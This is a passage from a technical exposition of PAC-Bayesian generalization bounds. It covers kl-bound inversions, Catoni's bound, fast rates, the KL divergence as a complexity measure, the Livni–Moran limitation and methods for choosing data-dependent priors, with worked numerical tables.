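The other inversion helps much more:

R(Q) ≤ q + b + √(2qb).

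The formula relies on the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ p − √(2qp − q²). Both sides are zero at p = q. As p increases from there, the left side rises at least as fast as the right, because the left side's slope is (1−q)/(1−p) − q/p, the right side's is 1 − q/√(2qp − q²), and the square root is at most p. In the example, the formula gives 0.161. García-Pérez and colleagues present it as new, but Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund had already derived it by a different method in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023).

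The following table compares the ceilings at three training losses, with b = 0.0835 throughout.

| Form | q = 0 | q = 0.02 | q = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-λ bound, λ = 60,000 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.508 |
| q + √(b/2) | 0.204 | 0.224 | 0.504 |
| q + √(2qb) + 2b | 0.167 | 0.245 | 0.691 |
| Thiemann's form, best γ | 0.167 | 0.205 | 0.622 |
| Quadratic with (1 − q)b | 0.167 | 0.202 | 0.555 |
| q + b + √(2qb) | 0.083 | 0.161 | 0.607 |
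| Inverted kl bound | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.501 |

No explicit form is best everywhere. At a training loss of 0.30, the risk may be close to one half, where the variance is about 1/4, so the square-root form is almost exact and the refined forms are much looser. Even at 0.02, Tolstikhin and Seldin's form is looser than the square root here because b is large. García-Pérez and colleagues compared the forms over the whole range of q and b and found that three are enough: the square root for the largest area, q + b + √(2qb) when q and b are both small, and the (1 − q) version for large training losses. The last case rarely matters because a classifier with a training loss of 0.8 is of little use.

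There is little reason to use any of them for a certificate, since the numerical inverse is never looser and takes very little computation. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) uses Tolstikhin and Seldin's rule to make its bounds readable and direct inversion in its experiments.

### Catoni's bound and the generic theorem

Catoni's 2007 monograph contains a bound that keeps λ but replaces the fluctuation term. Let β = λ/n, with λ fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

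R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−β r̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof of Catoni's bound differs from that of the fixed-λ bound in one step. The fixed-λ proof uses Hoeffding's lemma to bound the average of e^(−βℓ), where ℓ is the loss on one example. For a 0–1 loss with risk p, this average is exactly 1 − p(1 − e^(−β)), and for other losses in [0,1] with the same risk it can't be larger. Catoni's bound uses this expression in place of Hoeffding's limit, so it is never looser than the fixed-λ bound at the same λ. In the running example with λ = 60,000, β is 1, and Catoni's bound is 0.155, compared with 0.228 for the fixed-λ bound.

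A slightly looser version is easier to read. Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x,

R(Q) ≤ β/(1 − e^(−β)) × (r̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ).

The fluctuation term has become a factor that multiplies the training loss and the penalties, 1.58 at β = 1, and the ceiling is 0.164. (Alquier's tutorial has a sign slip in the exponent of this factor.)

The fixed-λ bound, Catoni's bound and the kl bound are all cases of one theorem, which Germain and colleagues proved in 2009 and Bégin and colleagues later extended. Choose, before seeing the data, a convex function Δ(q, p) that measures how far a training loss q is from a risk p. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

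Δ(r̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ))/n.

Here I is an upper limit on the average of e^(nΔ(r̂(h), R(h))) over samples, for any predictor h fixed in advance. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) computes I by treating the n losses as coin flips and taking the largest average over all possible risks.

The proof follows the fixed-λ proof, with nΔ(r̂(h), R(h)) in place of λ(R(h) − r̂(h)), and also uses Jensen's inequality. Because Δ is convex, Δ(r̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ E_{h∼Q}[Δ(r̂(h), R(h))].

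| Function Δ(q, p) | Value of I | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β(p − q) | at most e^(λ²/(8n)) | fixed-λ bound |
| −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−β))) − βq | 1 | Catoni's bound |
| kl(q‖p) | at most 2√n | kl bound |

The bounds in the last two rows are closely related because, for given q and p, the largest value of Catoni's function over all β is exactly kl(q‖p), attained at β = ln(p(1−q)/(q(1−p))). The kl bound therefore behaves like Catoni's bound with the best β for the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state that Catoni's formula holds for all β at once if ln(2√n/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

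In the running example the best β is 2.03 (λ ≈ 122,000), and a learner who had guessed it in advance would also get 0.134 from Catoni's bound. The same λ is a poor choice for the fixed-λ bound, which gives 0.315 because its fluctuation term grows in proportion to λ.

Foong and colleagues prove that, for any given sample, prior and posterior, no convex function Δ gives a tighter bound than the best of Catoni's bounds, which equals the inverted kl bound without the ln(2√n) term. In the running example this limit is 0.1342 and the kl bound gives 0.1343, so a different Δ could improve on the kl bound very little. With 60,000 examples, a substantially tighter bound requires a lower training loss, a smaller KL divergence or a different kind of proof.

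The gap between the kl bound and the limit is larger with little data. For 30 examples, a training loss of 0.02, a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1, the kl bound gives 0.232 and the limit is 0.161. In numerical tests at this sample size, Foong and colleagues found that Catoni's bound with one fixed β could come close to the limit when training losses and KL divergences were similar across samples. When half of the samples had a KL divergence of 1 nat and the other half 50 nats, the kl bound was better on average than Catoni's bound with any single β.

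### Fast and slow rates

If the training loss is zero, the binary kl reduces to −ln(1 − p), and the inverted kl bound has an exact formula:

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−b).

With b = 0.0835 this gives 0.080. For small b the ceiling is about b, so for a fixed KL divergence it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, call this a fast rate, and a gap proportional to 1/√n a slow rate. In the formula q + b + √(2qb), b shrinks like 1/n and √(2qb) like 1/√n, and b is the larger of these two terms when it exceeds twice the training loss.

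If the KL divergence stays at 5,000 nats while the sample grows, the inverted kl bound gives the following gaps between training loss and ceiling.

| Examples | Gap at training loss 0 | Gap at training loss 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.080 | 0.114 |
| 6 million | 0.00083 | 0.0063 |
| 600 million | 0.0000084 | 0.00058 |

At zero training loss, each hundredfold increase in data divides the gap by nearly 100. At a training loss of 0.02, the first increase divides it by 18 because b starts as the larger term. The second divides it by 11, close to the factor of 10 expected from a slow rate. In practice the KL divergence often changes with n too, in which case the rates describe how the bound depends on b rather than on n alone.

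The fast rate requires both a low training loss and a suitable form of the bound. The fixed-λ bound and the square-root form have a slow rate even at zero training loss, because they always allow for as much variance as a fair coin has. Alquier stresses this for neural networks, which can often fit their training data perfectly. Thiemann's form and Tolstikhin and Seldin's form have the fast rate, but at zero training loss both give 2b, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that b is enough.

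A zero training loss doesn't guarantee a low bound on the risk, since achieving it may require a large KL divergence. In the earlier example with 60,000 random labels and a prior uniform over all labellings, the training loss is zero but the KL divergence is 60,000 × ln 2, and the fixed-λ bound is 0.589. The kl bound is 1 − e^(−b) = 0.5001, almost exactly the true risk of 0.5, so the looseness of the fixed-λ bound came from its form, not from the KL term.

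### Training with a surrogate loss

A learner who wants a low certificate can train the network to minimise the bound itself, usually by gradient descent. This requires the derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights. The derivative of the 0–1 loss is zero nearly everywhere, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a predicted label. Averaging over Q smooths the loss, and the smoothed loss is easy to compute for linear classifiers with normally distributed weights. It is hard to compute for deep networks, so learners train them on a differentiable substitute, called a surrogate loss.

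Dziugaite and Roy trained with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))/ln 2, where the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the network's output. This loss is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the sign of f(x) is wrong, so it is never below the 0–1 loss. After training, they computed the certificate from the 0–1 loss instead. This is valid because the bound holds for every posterior, however it was found.

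The surrogate can still lead to a poor posterior, because its size affects the balance between fitting the data and staying near the prior. In the experiments of García-Pérez and colleagues, the 0–1 training loss was about 3.5 times the surrogate, a cross-entropy loss rescaled to stay between 0 and 1. Training on the surrogate therefore put too little weight on fitting the data. Training with the inverted kl bound gave a certificate of 0.356 on the 0–1 loss, while training with the looser formula q + b + √(2qb) gave 0.335, because that formula happens to put less weight on the KL term and so partly corrected the imbalance.

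García-Pérez and colleagues then multiplied the surrogate by a running estimate of the ratio between the two losses. They also computed the derivative of the inverted kl bound directly, so training didn't need an explicit formula. With both changes, the inverted bound gave the lowest certificate, 0.325, compared with 0.329 for q + b + √(2qb) and 0.345 for the quadratic form. When they instead tuned a separate weight on the KL term for each objective, all three reached 0.315. In these experiments, the choice of training formula mattered mainly because it set the relative weight of the training loss and the KL divergence.

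## How the KL divergence measures complexity

The KL term depends on two things: how probable the chosen predictors were under the prior, and how many of them the posterior keeps.

### Complexity as description length

If the posterior puts all its probability on one predictor h, its KL divergence from the prior P is ln(1/P(h)) nats, the same term as in the union bound with unequal shares. This is also a code length, because two people who agree on P in advance can design a code that identifies h in about log₂(1/P(h)) bits, with shorter codewords for more probable predictors. Naming one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely predictors takes 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that, conversely, any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, a "simple" predictor is therefore just one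 that the learner gave a high prior probability.

For a posterior spread over several predictors, the logarithm in the definition splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln(1/P(h)) ] − E_Q[ ln(1/Q(h)) ].

The first average is the description length of a predictor drawn from Q. The second is the entropy of Q, which measures the uncertainty about the predictor that remains under Q. In the class of 2²⁰ predictors, a posterior spread evenly over 1,024 of them has an average description length of 20 bits and an entropy of 10 bits. Its KL divergence is the difference, 10 bits or 6.9 nats, which is the earlier ln(M/K) with K = 1,024. The learner has in effect answered ten of the twenty yes-or-no questions needed to identify a single predictor.

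The same rule applies without counting predictors. If Q is the prior P restricted to any set A of predictors and rescaled to have total probability 1, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(A)), and no other posterior supported on A has a smaller divergence. The running example's divergence of 5,000 nats equals that of restricting the prior to a set with probability e^(−5000), or about 10^(−2171).

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, give an example with 500 training examples and a prior that puts equal weight on two predictors, whose training losses are 0 and 0.5. The posterior that minimises the fixed-λ bound at λ = 100 (their λ is the reciprocal of the one used here) puts almost all its weight on the perfect predictor. Its KL divergence from the prior is about ln 2, and the bound is 0.062. If the prior is instead concentrated on a single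 predictor with a training loss of 0.1, the KL divergence is zero, but the bound is 0.155. The first prior gives a lower bound despite its higher average training loss (0.25 against 0.1) because half its weight is on a predictor with zero training loss. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that, for most published forms of the bound, the lowest value any posterior can reach depends on the prior only through the distribution of training losses under it.

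### The Gaussian case

For neural networks, the prior is usually a normal distribution over the weights, like the posterior. Let P be N(0, σ²I), so that each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let Q be N(m, s²I), centred on the trained weights m. For a single weight w,

ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) = ln(σ/s) − (w − m)²/(2s²) + w²/(2σ²).

Under Q, the average of (w − m)² is s² and the average of w² is m² + s². Substituting these and adding up over d independent weights gives

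KL(Q‖P) = |m|²/(2σ²) + d·( ln(σ/s) + s²/(2σ²) − 1/2 ).

The term with |m|² grows with the square of the distance the posterior's centre has moved from the prior's, measured in units of the prior's width. The term with d is zero when s = σ and positive otherwise, because each weight is then determined more precisely under the posterior than under the prior (s < σ) or more loosely (s > σ).

The table gives the KL divergence for a million weights and the kl bound for n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and an assumed randomised training loss of 0.02.

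| Posterior | Distance (nats) | Narrowing (nats) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, s = σ/10 | 0 | 1,808,000 | 1.000 |
| m = 0, s = 0.99σ | 0 | 100 | 0.030 |
| each weight moved by 0.1σ, s = σ | 5,000 | 0 | 0.134 |
| each weight moved by 0.1σ, s = 0.9σ | 5,000 | 10,361 | 0.285 |

All four posteriors have the same number of weights, so the parameter count alone doesn't determine the KL divergence. The second row has a small KL divergence because its posterior is nearly the prior, but in practice a posterior that close to the prior would rarely reach a training loss of 0.02.

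The KL divergence from narrowing the posterior depends on how many weights the data constrain. Noise of variance s² on a weight with curvature a raises the average loss by about ½a·s², so the fixed-λ bound is lowest at s² = 1/(λa + 1/σ²), where σ is the prior's standard deviation. With λ = 60,000 and σ = 0.1, narrowing adds 1.56 nats for a weight with curvature 0.1 and nothing for a weight with no curvature, which keeps the prior's width. If 1,000 of a network's million weights have curvature 0.1 and the rest have none, narrowing adds about 1,560 nats in total.

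### VC dimension, norms and the reverse divergence

The VC dimension, the classical measure of complexity, is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, threshold rules on a line, which answer −1 up to some point and +1 beyond it, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1. Because the VC dimension depends only on the class, the resulting bound on the gap between training and true error is the same for every classifier in it. The KL divergence depends on the posterior and the prior, so two learners that use the same class but learn different posteriors can receive different guarantees.

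A norm, such as the length of the weight vector, describes an individual predictor. Many bounds for linear predictors contain the largest norm in the class, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that this is an artefact of the usual proof and doesn't make small weights inherently simpler. Adding one fixed vector to every weight vector in the class changes the norms but not the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs. The complexity depends on the radius of the set of weight vectors, wherever its centre lies. Similarly, |m|²/(2σ²) appears in the Gaussian formula only because the prior is centred at zero. With a prior centred at w₀, the term becomes |m − w₀|²/(2σ²).

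The order of the arguments matters too. The reverse divergence KL(P‖Q) averages over the prior, so it is large when Q gives very little probability to predictors that P favours. A learner should be free to do this, since most predictors fit badly. In a finite class, a posterior concentrated on one of M equally likely predictors has KL(Q‖P) = ln M, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite. For the Gaussian posterior with s = σ/10, the reverse divergence is about 47 nats per weight instead of 1.8. The bound uses KL(Q‖P) because its proof controls an average over the prior, which only weakly constrains predictors to which the prior assigns almost no probability.

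### Infinite values and changes of coordinates

In the Gaussian formula, each tenfold reduction of s adds about 2.3 nats per weight, so the divergence from a continuous prior becomes infinite as the posterior shrinks to a single predictor. Because computers store weights with finite precision, a learner could use a discrete prior, which keeps the divergence finite but still large. A uniform prior over the 2³² values of a 32-bit number gives 22 nats per weight, or 22 million nats for a million weights. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) also point out, in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, that the noise added by randomising usually lifts the training loss above zero, so the bound loses its fast rate.

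The divergence is also infinite if Q gives any probability to predictors outside the prior's support, even if they hardly affect the risk. Suppose Q gives a probability of 0.001 to a predictor with prior probability zero. Removing that predictor and rescaling the rest gives a posterior Q′. The loss is at most 1, so R(Q) ≤ R(Q′) + 0.001, and the ordinary bound covers R(Q′).

By contrast, changing coordinates does not affect the KL divergence as long as P and Q change together. Multiplying every weight by 1,000 also multiplies m, s and σ by 1,000, so the divergence stays the same. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* states this for every invertible transformation. The 1,000-fold rescaling, however, divides curvature by a million.

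A transformation that merges several weight settings into one isn't invertible, and it can lower the divergence. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, prove an exact split for such cases:

KL over weights = KL over functions + average KL among weight settings that compute the same function.

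The training loss and the risk depend only on the function, so the last term raises the bound even though it has no bearing on the predictions. For example, a layer of 1,000 hidden units has 1,000! orderings. If the prior treats the units alike, a posterior narrow enough to single out one ordering adds ln(1,000!), or about 5,912 nats, to the divergence, which is more than the whole divergence in the running example.

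Honavar and colleagues also show that the function term is the lowest KL divergence of any posterior with the same distribution over functions. The Gibbs posterior, which minimises the fixed-λ bound, attains this minimum because it reweights the prior by the training loss alone, and so reweights all weight settings that give the same function equally. Gaussian posteriors around one trained network generally don't attain it. The function term is hard to compute, however. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) studies networks in which scaling up the weights into a hidden unit can be offset by scaling down the weights out of it, leaving the function unchanged. Mapping P and Q to a space where networks that differ only by such rescalings are identical never increases the divergence, but the new divergence is usually harder to compute.

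### Thresholds on a line

The KL term fails on some easy problems, even with the best prior. Let the classifier be a threshold between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. After training, let Q be uniform over the gap between the two neighbouring inputs with different labels. Catoni's *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* similarly works with the set of thresholds that give the same response on the training patterns. The KL divergence is then ln(1/gap). With 1,000 evenly spread inputs, the gap is about 0.001 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. If all the inputs lie in an interval of width 10^(−100), the gap is about 10^(−103) and the KL divergence is 237 nats, although the learning problem is no harder. A prior uniform over that interval would bring the KL divergence back to 6.9 nats.

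Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that no learner can rely on this remedy for every source. For thresholds on the natural numbers, any learner that picks a threshold consistent with its data reaches an error below 1/4, with 99% confidence, from fewer than 50 examples. Yet for any sample size n, any learner and any number K, however large, their corollary shows that there is a source, labelled without error by some threshold, on which the learner fails to combine low error with a small KL divergence. On that source, for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either KL(Q‖P) > K or R(Q) > 1/4. This holds even if the prior depends on the source, but the learner may not depend on it, because it has to work for all sources.

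For example, suppose the learner uses the gap-filling posterior and the inputs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the gap's upper end is the training example at 2^(−j), at least half of the gap, and so at least half of Q, lies between 2^(−(j+1)) and 2^(−j). These intervals don't overlap for different j, so if j is equally likely to take any of L values, a single prior can give the L intervals an average probability of at most 1/L. For a typical j, the divergence is then at least about ½·ln(L/4), which grows without limit as the source uses more inputs. Spreading Q evenly on a logarithmic scale would prevent this growth for these inputs, but not for inputs that shrink even faster.

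Livni and Moran extend the argument to every learner with Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in sufficiently large sets. They find a large set of inputs on which the learner's answer depends almost exactly on only the order and labels of the examples. On this set, a learner with low risk must switch abruptly from −1 to +1 near one of its training examples. Moving that example moves the switch, so no prior can be close to the posteriors for most of its possible positions.

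The quantitative theorem for thresholds on N points states that for any γ between 0 and 1 there is a source such that, with probability at least 1/16, either the divergence is at least of order (γ²/n²)·ln(Φ/n), up to logarithmic factors, or the risk exceeds 1/2 − γ − n/Φ. Here Φ is N after n successive logarithms, divided by (10n/γ)^(3n). The bound therefore depends very weakly on N, which the paper calls perhaps the biggest caveat. The theorem only shows that the required sample size grows at least like log* N, the number of logarithms it takes to bring N down to 1, which is 5 for N = 2⁶⁴.

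The limitation does not matter in practice for numbers stored on a computer. With a uniform prior over 2⁶⁴ thresholds, the KL divergence is at most 44.4 nats. For 10,000 examples, zero training loss and δ = 0.05, the kl bound then limits the expected loss to about 0.5%.

Reviewers of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) raised two objections, according to its NeurIPS meta-review. The first was that the paper analyses a loose form of the bound. This objection carries little weight, because the theorem concerns the KL divergence itself, and every bound that rises towards 1 with the divergence fails in the same way. The second was that one-dimensional classification has little practical interest. The authors replied that the result applies to any class that contains the one-dimensional thresholds, including linear classifiers in higher dimensions.

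*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) identifies exactly which classes have a successful learner whose KL divergence grows more slowly than n, so that the gap in the bound vanishes. If the prior may depend on the source, such a learner exists exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. For thresholds on an unbounded domain it is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1. If one prior has to work for all sources, such a learner exists exactly when the class has a learner that satisfies pure differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training example barely changes the probability of any output. In that case, some prior gives the predictors that fit any given sample a probability of at least 1/q(n), where q is a polynomial. The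 learner can draw from this prior until a predictor fits, which keeps the KL divergence to at most ln q(n) nats.

The main reply to Livni and Moran changes what the prior may depend on. Grünwald and colleagues pair each of the n training examples with an example from an imaginary second sample, called the "ghost" sample. The prior may depend on the n pairs but not on which member of each pair is the training example. For thresholds, the 2n inputs divide the line into at most 2n + 1 intervals, so the rules can label the inputs in at most 2n + 1 ways. A uniform prior over these labellings gives a divergence of at most ln(2n + 1) nats, or 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, wherever the inputs lie. For a class of VC dimension d, Grünwald and colleagues show that the divergence is at most d·ln(2n) for a suitable learner that minimises the training loss. Nobody needs to collect the ghost sample, because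 this limit holds for any ghost sample. Since such a prior can be discrete, the method also covers deterministic predictors. According to Lugosi and Neu (2023), in *Online-to-PAC Conversions*, Audibert and Catoni had already introduced priors of this kind, and a PAC-Bayesian argument that uses them recovers all the classical PAC-learning bounds.

Even with a ghost sample, the bound can be too loose. Stability arguments, which are based on how much the result changes when one training example changes, show that suitably tuned gradient descent on convex losses has an excess risk of order 1/√n even in the worst case. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez et al., 2022) constructs problems on which neither McAllester's bound nor the ghost-sample version can establish this rate. It also proves that the related mutual-information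 bounds can't recover the rate by analysing a copy of the algorithm with Gaussian noise added to its final weights, because enough noise to control the information raises the training loss too much.

### A divergence that can beat KL

The predictor with prior probability zero showed that a tiny part of Q can make the KL divergence very large. Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace it with a divergence that is less sensitive to such parts. Writing x(h) for Q(h)/P(h) − 1, they define

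D(Q, P; c) = E_P[ |x(h)| · √ln(1 + c²·x(h)²) ].

They call it the ZCP divergence, after Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis, whose work on online learning inspired it. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for all posteriors and all sample sizes at once,

R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + ( √2·D(Q, P; √(2n)/δ) + 2 + √ln(2√n/δ) ) / √n.

The proof replaces the exponential in the Donsker–Varadhan formula with one that contains the squared gap between training loss and risk. It controls the average of this new exponential under the prior by comparing it with a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

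The advantage comes from the total variation distance TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to the same event and is never more than 1. The ZCP divergence is at most 2√(2·KL·TV), plus a term proportional to TV that grows very slowly with c. The standard square-root bound depends on √KL, so the new bound is never worse in order of magnitude, and much better when the KL divergence is large but TV is small.

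One of their examples has two predictors. The posterior gives one of them a small probability p, and the prior gives it p·e^(−1/p²), so the KL divergence is about 1/p but KL·TV stays below 1. For p = 0.001, n = 60,000 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the KL divergence is 1,000 nats. The square-root form then bounds the gap by 0.092 and the ZCP bound by 0.029. But a learner can get 0.010 by dropping the rare predictor, adding 0.001 to the risk and applying the ordinary KL bound to the rest. Their Gaussian example has a similar structure, with a fraction p of the posterior spread far more widely than the prior.

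In the running example, however, the KL divergence is 5,000 nats and Q and P barely overlap, so TV is close to 1 and does not tighten the bound. If ln(Q(h)/P(h)) is near 5,000 for almost every draw from Q, the ZCP bound gives a gap of about 0.62, three times the 0.204 of the square-root form. "Better than KL" refers to orders of magnitude, and the constants make the older bound tighter in the regime where neural-network certificates usually lie.

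Kuzborskij and colleagues also derive a version of the kl bound that replaces the KL divergence with a quantity of order KL·√TV, with an additional factor of ln^(3/2)(n) for large samples. They leave open whether either bound is the best possible. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses another family, the power-β divergences, and covers sub-Gaussian losses, whereas an earlier set of bounds built on a similar tool required losses in [0,1]. It compares the posterior with the average posterior over all possible samples. A learner can't compute that average without knowing the data distribution, so the result is more useful for analysing a learning algorithm than for certifying one trained model.

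## How the choice of prior sets the size of the KL term

The KL term measures how much the posterior, the distribution over weights that training produces, differs from the prior, a distribution chosen before training begins. With the same data and training method, the choice of prior can determine whether the bound is tight or vacuous.

### The average posterior

The best possible guess depends on the learner's own behaviour. Let Q_S be the posterior that the learner produces from the sample S, and let Q̄ be the average of Q_S over all samples the source could produce. To draw a predictor from Q̄, one would collect a fresh sample, train on it and draw from the resulting posterior. For any prior P fixed without the data,

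E_S[ KL(Q_S‖P) ] = E_S[ KL(Q_S‖Q̄) ] + KL(Q̄‖P).

This follows from splitting ln(Q_S/P) into ln(Q_S/Q̄) + ln(Q̄/P) and averaging each term. The second average is zero when P = Q̄ and positive otherwise, so Q̄ gives the lowest KL divergence on average. The first average is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor, which is how many nats of information a predictor drawn from the posterior carries about the sample.

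Suppose that a trained weight varies around 1 from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the learner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best prior is the average posterior, a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.02. Its expected KL divergence equals the mutual information, which is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats per weight. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives 2.31 nats per weight. For a million independent weights, even the best prior gives 347,000 nats, so the weights vary too much from sample to sample for any prior to prevent a vacuous bound with 60,000 examples.

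Since Q̄ depends on the unknown source, every practical method replaces it with something the learner can construct, and each has its own price.

### Catoni's localisation

Catoni's substitute is the low-risk prior of the local bounds described earlier. Its density is proportional to P(h)·e^(−βR(h)), with β fixed in advance.

The gain is large for weights that the data constrain strongly. In the earlier example of a weight with curvature 0.1, a prior of width 0.1 and λ = 60,000, narrowing the posterior added 1.56 nats to the KL term. If the risk has the same curvature and β is 30,000, the localised prior is already narrow, and narrowing the posterior adds 0.09 nats. The distance term also shrinks, because it now measures the distance from roughly the best weight instead of from zero. An error of 0.01 in the trained weight adds 0.16 nats.

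To turn this into a certificate, the learner starts from the identity

KL(Q‖P_β) = KL(Q‖P) + βR(Q) + ln E_P[ e^(−βR(h)) ],

where P_β is the localised prior. The last two terms contain the unknown risk. The learner can move βR(Q) to the left-hand side of the bound and limit the final term with a second PAC-Bayesian bound, which shows that the risk is not much lower than the training loss. The first step means dividing everything by 1 − β/λ, which doubles the fluctuation and confidence terms at β = λ/2. The second adds further terms of the same kind.

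For this reason, localisation is more useful for proving rates than for computing certificates. With an ordinary prior, the KL from narrowing the posterior grows like ½ ln λ per weight, which puts a factor of ln n in the bound. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) gives a rate of order d·ln(n)/n for d parameters under a standard condition on the prior. It then optimises a localised bound over the prior and obtains mutual information. According to Alquier, researchers missed Catoni's technique and later rediscovered it as "mutual information bounds".

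### A union bound over prior scales

The simplest practical method is to fix all of the prior except one number and use the data to choose that number. Dziugaite and Roy centred their prior at the network's random starting weights, which don't depend on the labels, and used the data to select its variance from the grid 0.1·e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, …. They gave the j-th prior a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ. These shares add up to 1, so the bound holds for all the priors at once.

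Choosing a variance of 0.001 corresponds to j ≈ 461 and adds a union-bound penalty of ln(π²j²/6), about 12.8 nats. A wrong scale adds far more. If the prior is twice as wide as the posterior in each of a million weights, the KL divergence is at least 318,000 nats. A union bound over a few numbers is therefore nearly always worthwhile, but it can't determine where to centre the prior for a million weights.

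### Training the prior on part of the data

For that, the learner can split the sample. It trains the prior on m examples and evaluates the bound on the other n − m. In the version that Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021) give in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, the kl bound becomes

kl(r̂₂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ) ) / (n−m),

where r̂₂ is the average loss on the n − m remaining examples. The learner may still train the posterior on all n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) traces the idea to Seeger.

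Training the prior on some of the examples leaves fewer for the bound, so its denominator is smaller. In the running example, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats gave a kl bound of 0.134. If the learner trains the prior on half the examples, the KL divergence has to fall below about 2,500 nats for the bound to improve. Priors trained on data usually bring it much lower. At 50 nats, with the same loss on the remaining half, the bound is 0.030.

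Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, study the best prior that may depend on a subset of the sample. This prior is the average posterior given that subset, and the posterior's expected KL divergence from it is the mutual information that the remaining examples contribute. With λ/n held fixed, it gives a smaller KL term than the ideal prior Q̄ only if the subset supplies more than its share of the total information. For example, the first 20% of the data would have to supply more than 20% of the information.

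A learner that treats independent examples alike can't meet this condition if both priors are unrestricted. When examples are independent, knowing the others can't reduce the information that an example adds, so later examples contribute at least as much as earlier ones. If the weight is an average over the examples and the prior has a fixed width, setting the prior's centre from half the sample halves both the expected squared distance and the denominator, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

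In deep learning, the order of the examples matters because the learner trains first on the prior's batch and starts the rest of training from the resulting weights. The early examples therefore decide which of many possible solutions the network ends up near. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues find that a data-dependent prior can then turn a vacuous bound into a non-vacuous one. The larger practical gain from splitting the sample probably comes from replacing a random starting point, since Q̄ is unknown and almost any starting point learned from data is better than a random one.

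### Updating the prior in stages

Sample splitting wastes information, because the examples that trained the prior play no part in evaluating the final bound. In *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024), Wu, Zhang, Chérief-Abdellatif and Seldin recover some of it. They divide the data into batches and train a sequence of distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each serving as the prior for the next. For a number γ between 0 and 1, they write the risk at stage t as

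R(Q_t) = [ R(Q_t) − γR(Q_{t−1}) ] + γR(Q_{t−1}).

The learner bounds the bracket using all the batches that Q_{t−1} hasn't used. The final term is the risk from the previous stage, which already has a bound, so even the first batch contributes to the final bound. With γ = 1/2 and four stages, a gap of 0.10 in the first bound adds only 0.0125 to the last. The bracket is also easier to estimate than a risk when successive predictors make mostly the same mistakes. The bracketed difference is 0.5 if both predictors err on an example and zero if both are right, so it fluctuates about half as much as the loss itself.

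### Differentially private priors

A learner can even choose the prior from the whole sample, provided the choice is differentially private. Dziugaite and Roy worked out this method in 2018. The privacy level ε means that changing one example changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Such a prior can follow broad patterns in the sample but can't memorise particular examples. All n examples stay in the bound, and the numerator grows by

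ln 2 + nε²/2 + ε√( n·ln(4/δ)/2 ).

For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7 nats at ε = 0.01, 337 nats at ε = 0.1 and 30,000 nats at ε = 1. A private prior with ε around 0.1 tightens the bound if it lowers the KL divergence by more than 337 nats. Such a prior is hard to find because private training adds noise, which usually makes a deep network much less accurate at an ε this small.

### Priors that favour short descriptions

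The remaining approach uses no training data for the prior and relies on the link between probability and code length from the previous section. If the trained network is compressed to a file of L bits, the KL term is L·ln 2 nats, provided that no file in the code is the beginning of another. The certificate then covers that one compressed network without any random draws. Zhou and colleagues used this approach in 2019 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

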